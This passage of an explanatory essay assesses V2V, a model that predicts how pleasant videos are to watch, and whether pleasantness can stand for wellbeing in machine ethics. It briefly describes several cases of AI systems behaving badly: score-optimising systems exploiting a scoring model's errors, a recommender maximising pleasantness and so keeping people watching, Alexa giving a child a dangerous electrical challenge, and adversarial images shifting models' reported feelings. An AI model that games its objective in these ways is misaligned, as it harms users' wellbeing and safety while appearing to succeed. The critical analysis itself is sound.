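A model can also rate videos directly, without training on viewers' reports. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to rate 550 short clips for 80 emotions. For each clip, they measured the correlation between Gemini's 80 ratings and people's ratings, where 1 means that the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.374 across the clips. When the researchers split the human ratings into two groups, the correlation between the groups averaged only 0.313.

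Gemini's higher correlation doesn't show that it predicts people's feelings better than other people do, because each human group had only two raters per emotion. One person's unusual reaction could shift the result a lot. If such reactions are independent of each other, even a perfect prediction of the average viewer's ratings would correlate with a group of two at only about 0.56 (the square root of 0.313), and Gemini's 0.374 is well below that.

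The figures also describe the mix of emotions within one clip, while V2V is about differences between clips. Asanuma and colleagues came closer to measuring those differences when they tested which clips produced similar feelings. The two human groups had a correlation of 0.859 with each other, and Gemini had a correlation of 0.558 with the human ratings. Gemini did well on clips that provoke a strong reaction from a single frame, such as a needle piercing skin, but badly on clips whose meaning depends on how events unfold. When a person on a sledge narrowly missed a car, viewers mostly reported relief, while Gemini's strongest prediction was amusement. V2V's near-miss videos from nonononoyes would be difficult for the same reason.

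Several studies from 2026 are closer to V2V because they concern valence or pleasure. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), the best models' ratings of still images correlated with human ratings at above 0.75, though the models did less well on arousal and tended to overestimate how strongly people would react. Results for video are weaker. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three openly available models rate the valence of three animated films frame by frame. Students rated the same films continuously with a joystick. Correlations between the models' and students' ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.64, depending on the model and the film, and averaged 0.43 after the researchers allowed for the delay in people's reactions. The models agreed with each other more than with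 the students.

The models saw each frame without the ones before it, which partly explains the weak results. With descriptions of earlier frames added, agreement generally held steady or improved for two of the three models. In a follow-up, *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model reached 0.74 on one film after the researchers averaged its ratings over 20 seconds. Most V2V videos are shorter than 20 seconds, so the result shows that the model could follow the broad mood of a film but not that it could judge a short clip.

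Dab and colleagues built a model specifically to predict how much pleasure a video produces, and it chose the correct level at best 66% of the time. This result cannot be compared directly with STAM's 86.7%, because that figure measures how often STAM chose the more pleasant of two videos.

Predicting one person's reaction is even harder. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni the age, sex and other details of 673 American adults, and asked the models to predict each person's ratings of short Instagram videos. The ratings covered emotional arousal, dramatic impact and novelty, but not pleasantness. Agreement with the real person was 0.14 for both models, compared with 0.29 between people. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised agreement to 0.23 for Gemini and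 0.19 for Qwen.

Part of Gemini's problem was that its ratings were too low, averaging 2.66 on a seven-point scale when people's averaged 3.51. A shift like this lowers the agreement measure but doesn't affect an ordinary correlation, which was 0.38 for Gemini. It wouldn't affect V2V either, since subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order of the videos unchanged.

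## Whether pleasantness can stand for wellbeing in machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial systems behave morally. If a system could predict how good or bad an outcome would be for people, it could use that prediction to choose its actions. V2V is one of several attempts to learn such predictions from human judgements of pleasantness. The first attempts used text.

### From text scenarios to videos

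*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests how well language models predict people's moral judgements. One of its five parts covers utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise wellbeing. Workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by pleasantness. In one pair, someone learns that they have cancer, either on their birthday or on their wedding day, and the birthday scenario is ranked as less bad. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers dropped pairs with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000. They trained models with the same loss that V2V later used. The best model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly on the ordinary test set and 67.4% on a harder one.

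ETHICS workers judged how pleasant each scenario would be for the person in it, while V2V's workers mainly judged how pleasant a video is to watch. This difference matters for a machine that has to choose actions, because viewers may enjoy something that harms the person in the video. If a skateboarder falls and breaks a wrist, the video may still amuse thousands of people, and its V2V score would reflect the injury only if seeing it made the video less pleasant to watch.

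In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), several of the same researchers used ETHICS to steer a program that plays text adventure games. They took 25 games from the 1980s and marked the immoral actions in their source code, grading each from 1 to 3. The program normally picks actions based on their predicted points. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a separate language model that scores how immoral an action is. If the score passes a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the action's value, which in effect rules it out.

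The main version of the conscience used the part of ETHICS on commonsense morality, not pleasantness. It cut the average immorality score from 3.13 to 1.90 with almost no loss of progress in the games. Switching to the pleasantness model raised the score to 2.44 but lowered the figure for the gravest acts from 0.054 to 0.040. The average may have been higher because the model receives each action as a sentence beginning with "I". Stealing a jewel may be quite pleasant for the thief, so a model that scores the thief's pleasure is unlikely to block it.

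Mazeika and colleagues say this earlier work steered agents with "wellbeing scores", but only the second version did. They extended the scoring to video but did not use V2V to steer an agent or a recommender.

The *Happiness* section of Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book, presents V2V as a step towards a "general purpose wellbeing function", which would assign a number to the effect of any action on human wellbeing. It describes the V2V and ETHICS models as early examples, each limited to its own domain. It also lists questions that anyone building a full function would have to settle, including how much the happiness of future people counts and how much risk to accept. The section mistakenly says the V2V model learns from "auditory cues", although the clips are silent.

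The textbook illustrates the idea with a ten-year-old girl who asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge. Alexa told her to plug a charger halfway into a socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. A wellbeing function might give that action a score of −6, and the system could then suggest something else.

### The case for pleasure

In the appendix on risks from advanced AI, Mazeika and colleagues explain why they measure pleasure. They argue that people's values come from experience and that emotions are a large part of experience, so a system that predicts feelings captures much of what people value. They also call pleasure an intrinsic good, meaning it is good for its own sake.

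Mazeika and colleagues call pleasure the "foremost" intrinsic good in their NeurIPS supplement, but the "least contentious" one in the preprint of the same paper. The preprint's claim is much easier to defend, because nearly every theory of wellbeing counts pleasure as good. It supports giving pleasantness some weight in a machine's goals. Calling pleasure "foremost" places it above friendship and knowledge, which many philosophers would dispute. Neither claim makes pleasure the only good, so neither justifies treating a pleasantness score as a complete measure of wellbeing.

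The rest of the argument is against relying on choices or preferences. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and then treat getting what they want as being better off. Mazeika and colleagues reject both steps, because people make choices they later regret and can want things that do them no good.

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a cheap pill gives no pleasure but is highly addictive. Someone who takes it will strongly want another every day and can easily get one. If wellbeing were the number of satisfied preferences, becoming addicted would make this person better off.

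The philosopher Peter Singer, who used to favour preferences and now favours pleasure, asks which preferences should count. An angry person may want to hit someone but would not want to after calming down. Some preferences rest on ignorance, and others concern what happens after a person's death. Singer also cites John Rawls's example of a man whose greatest wish is to count the blades of grass in a lawn, though this won't make him happy.

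These cases show that satisfying a preference doesn't always make a life better, but they don't establish that pleasure is the right measure. Parfit discussed a version of the preference theory that counts only preferences about one's life as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. The grass counter is also a problem for hedonism, because if he loved every minute of counting, a hedonist would have to say that his life was going very well. The textbook uses the same example to support the view that some activities are better for people than others, whatever they enjoy or want.

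V2V also depends on preferences more than this argument suggests. Workers answered the pleasantness question by choosing how strongly they preferred one video over another. The question was mainly about other workers' opinions, and nobody measured feelings as they happened.

### Income and happiness

Mazeika and colleagues also argue that wealth is a poor proxy for wellbeing. They note that real US output per person has more than doubled since 1970, while reported happiness has not increased. They cite a 2010 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton to support their claim that more economic power does not improve wellbeing beyond a certain point.

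Kahneman revised that finding in 2023, a few months after V2V's release, in a paper with Barbara Mellers and Matthew Killingsworth, whose data had contradicted his. They found that happiness levels off at higher incomes only among the least happy people. For everyone else, it keeps rising with the logarithm of income, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds about as much happiness as going from $50,000 to $100,000.

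The claim of a general plateau is therefore wrong, though the V2V paper's milder claim of diminishing returns holds up. The 2023 paper doesn't address the flat national trend, because it compared richer and poorer people rather than one decade with another. Kahneman and his co-authors traced the earlier error partly to yes-or-no questions that couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness. Mazeika and colleagues had made the same objection to labelling videos "positive" or "negative".

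### Objections to hedonism

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they wanted while plugged into it. A hedonist has to say that plugging in would make a person's life go better, but most people dislike the idea. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) suggests imagining that you are the last person alive, so that duties to others can't explain reluctance to plug in. The main reason people give is that they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists can reply that people may also be afraid of the machine breaking down or attached to the life they already have.

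A V2V model cannot account for this objection. Its only input is video frames, so it would give the same score to a video of a real kitten and a convincing AI-generated one. A hedonist would consider this correct as long as both feel equally good to watch.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that some psychologists who study happiness reject hedonism in favour of an Aristotelian view of this kind. The textbook raises this objection to hedonism in connection with wireheading, which originally meant stimulating the brain's pleasure centres with an electrode. A powerful AI told to maximise happiness might do something similar to everyone. Adding autonomy to the list of goods would count against forcing this on people.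 But the textbook also notes that if nothing is good for people unless they choose it and enjoy it, the other items on the list may add little.

A video can also be unpleasant to watch and still do the viewer good. A clip on how to recognise a stroke is alarming, and V2V's workers would probably rank it well below a clip of a sleeping kitten, but it might save the life of the viewer's father. A hedonist can agree that the clip does good, because it prevents much more suffering than it causes. But V2V's workers judged only the experience of watching, so their rankings leave out such later benefits.

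That experience is a tiny part of a life. The textbook cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that the "psychological present" lasts about three seconds, which gives a 70-year life roughly half a billion waking moments. An average V2V clip lasts about five of them. Mazeika and colleagues quote Kahneman's Nobel lecture in support of measuring experience, but in a 2018 interview he said it was much more important for people to be satisfied with the story of their lives.

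### Adding up scores

Even if only pleasure mattered, utilitarianism would require adding it up across people, and V2V's scores are not suited to that. In the ETHICS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues note that utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what they represent. An ordering such as V2V's determines even less, since any numbers in the right order fit it.

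Suppose a system has to choose one video for Ann and Ben to watch together.

| | Kitten video | Skiing video |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's score | 3 | 1 |
| Ben's score | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |
| Ben's score, tripled | 3 | 6 |
| New total | 6 | 7 |

Tripling Ben's scores leaves his order of preference unchanged, but the skiing video now has the higher total. Choosing between the two sets of totals requires a common unit for Ann's pleasure and Ben's, which comparisons between videos don't provide.

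A V2V model gives each video one score for everybody, which avoids the problem but removes the differences between people that a utilitarian needs to weigh. The NeurIPS supplement describes a hypothetical future AI that helps design national policies, and argues that such an AI should detect when a policy would badly harm one group. V2V is poorly suited to training this kind of system because its agreement filter removed most of the pairs on which people were divided.

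The lack of a zero point causes a different problem when the number of experiences can change. If every clip in a feed scores 0.5, each extra clip raises the total, so the best feed never ends. Subtracting 1 from every score keeps the clips in the same order, but each now scores −0.5, so the best feed is empty. A recommender that maximized the total of mostly positive scores would tend to keep people watching for as long as possible, which is the problem with watch time that V2V was meant to avoid.

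For the same reason, the −6 in the textbook's Alexa example means only that the action ranks below actions with higher scores, not that it would make the girl's life worse.

Researchers who ask people directly about their wellbeing have similar difficulties. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a paper on happiness surveys, gives two conditions for treating ratings as real quantities. Each step on the scale must represent the same change in happiness, and that change must be the same for everyone. The neutral point, where a life is neither good nor bad, is also disputed. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) discusses where it falls on a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction. Five is arguably too high, but zero is arguably too low because it would mean that even a life of constant agony couldn't be bad.

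### A zero point for AI models

Mazeika, Basart and Hendrycks, who co-wrote V2V, have since worked on estimating a zero point for AI models rather than people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* project, released in April 2026, measures "functional wellbeing", which means behaving as though some experiences are good and others bad, whether or not the model is conscious. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes the method. The researchers gave a language model transcripts of two conversations, presented as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then fitted a utility to each conversation and estimated the zero point, where good experiences give way to bad ones.

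On the resulting scale, positive personal reflection scores 2.30, coding 0.70, handling nonsensical input −0.04, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules −1.63. The models also tried to end bad conversations when they could, which is some evidence that the zero point marks a real difference in behaviour.

Williams argues that the method does not adequately separate pleasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play. A model might choose the kinder conversation because it judges kindness to be better, or because a helpful assistant would be expected to say so. The researchers also asked models to rate single conversations from 1 to 7. These ratings correlated only 0.47 on average with the comparisons, though agreement was better in larger models.

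The project's web page does not mention V2V. Williams traces its method to another paper led by Mazeika, on language models' choices between hypothetical states of the world. V2V could have had its own rough zero point if workers had also said whether they preferred watching each clip to watching a blank screen.

### What happens when a system optimises the score

Any system that searches for high scores will tend to find the scoring model's mistakes. One model in ETHICS, for example, scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000 (15.2 against 14.9), and "Everyone on Earth died" above being in a severe car accident. It also scored pulling the lever in a trolley problem, which kills one person to save three, above doing nothing (−4.6 against −7.9). The textbook presents this last result as a sensible judgement about wellbeing, but the model's errors in the other two comparisons are a reason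 not to trust it very far.

Ordinary random errors also become a problem when a system picks only the top results. Suppose a clip's score is its true pleasantness plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If a recommender picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 clips, that clip will typically score about 4.6 standard deviations of true pleasantness above average. On average, half of that margin is error, so the clip's true pleasantness is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.2 for the most pleasant clip in the collection. V2V's accuracy figures don't measure this effect, because the test pairs were not selected for high scores.

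People who make videos could also exploit the model. STAM reads at most 16 evenly spaced frames, so someone who knew which ones could put pleasant images in those frames and fill the rest of the video with advertising. In a more extreme case, researchers in the AI Wellbeing project optimised images to raise models' expressed preferences. The resulting images look like noise to people but greatly change the models' reports of how they feel.

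Mazeika and colleagues suggest using heart-rate monitors and EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, to get around unreliable self-reports. These could catch some errors by careless or mistaken annotators. But a fast heartbeat can mean delight or terror, so heart rate is a better guide to arousal than to valence. Better measurements also wouldn't stop a system from exploiting mistakes in a model trained on them.

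The strongest defence of V2V is that it was released for research, to find out whether models can predict feelings at all. A benchmark can be useful for that even if its score would make a bad target. However, the V2V paper also expresses the hope that this kind of work will lead to better objectives for AI systems, and the objections in this section apply to that aim.

### Emodiversity as a safeguard

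Mazeika and colleagues recognise that a system could fill people's lives with mindless stimulation, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where a pleasure drug keeps society content. They propose making emodiversity, or variety of emotions, one of the system's objectives. A video that evokes calmness and awe equally scores 2 on their measure.

Applying the measure to each video would not prevent monotony. A feed could show the same clip a hundred times and score 2 every time. Another feed could rotate through ten clips that each evoke a single, different emotion. Each clip would score only 1, but the viewer's emotions pooled over the whole feed would score 10. A useful safeguard would therefore have to measure what one person feels over a day or a week.

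Maximising emotional variety could also mean adding disgust and horror. The paper suggests leaving out negative emotions, since variety among positive ones matters more for wellbeing. That would exclude horror, but it also would not count the sadness of a good film as valuable. Nor does variety answer Nozick's objection, since an experience machine could supply every positive emotion in turn.

### Persuasion and addictive content

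Advertisers and political campaigns could use a model that predicts feelings to manipulate viewers. They could score hundreds of versions of a video and show the one most likely to frighten or charm their audience. Mazeika and colleagues warn of this risk but hope the benefits will outweigh it, particularly if the technology helps counteract addictive recommendations based on engagement.

But a feed of pleasant videos may be just as addictive as one that makes people angry, and maximising total pleasantness would not require a recommender to help people stop watching. The authors oppose such uses of the datasets and call for monitoring of the technology and possible regulation.
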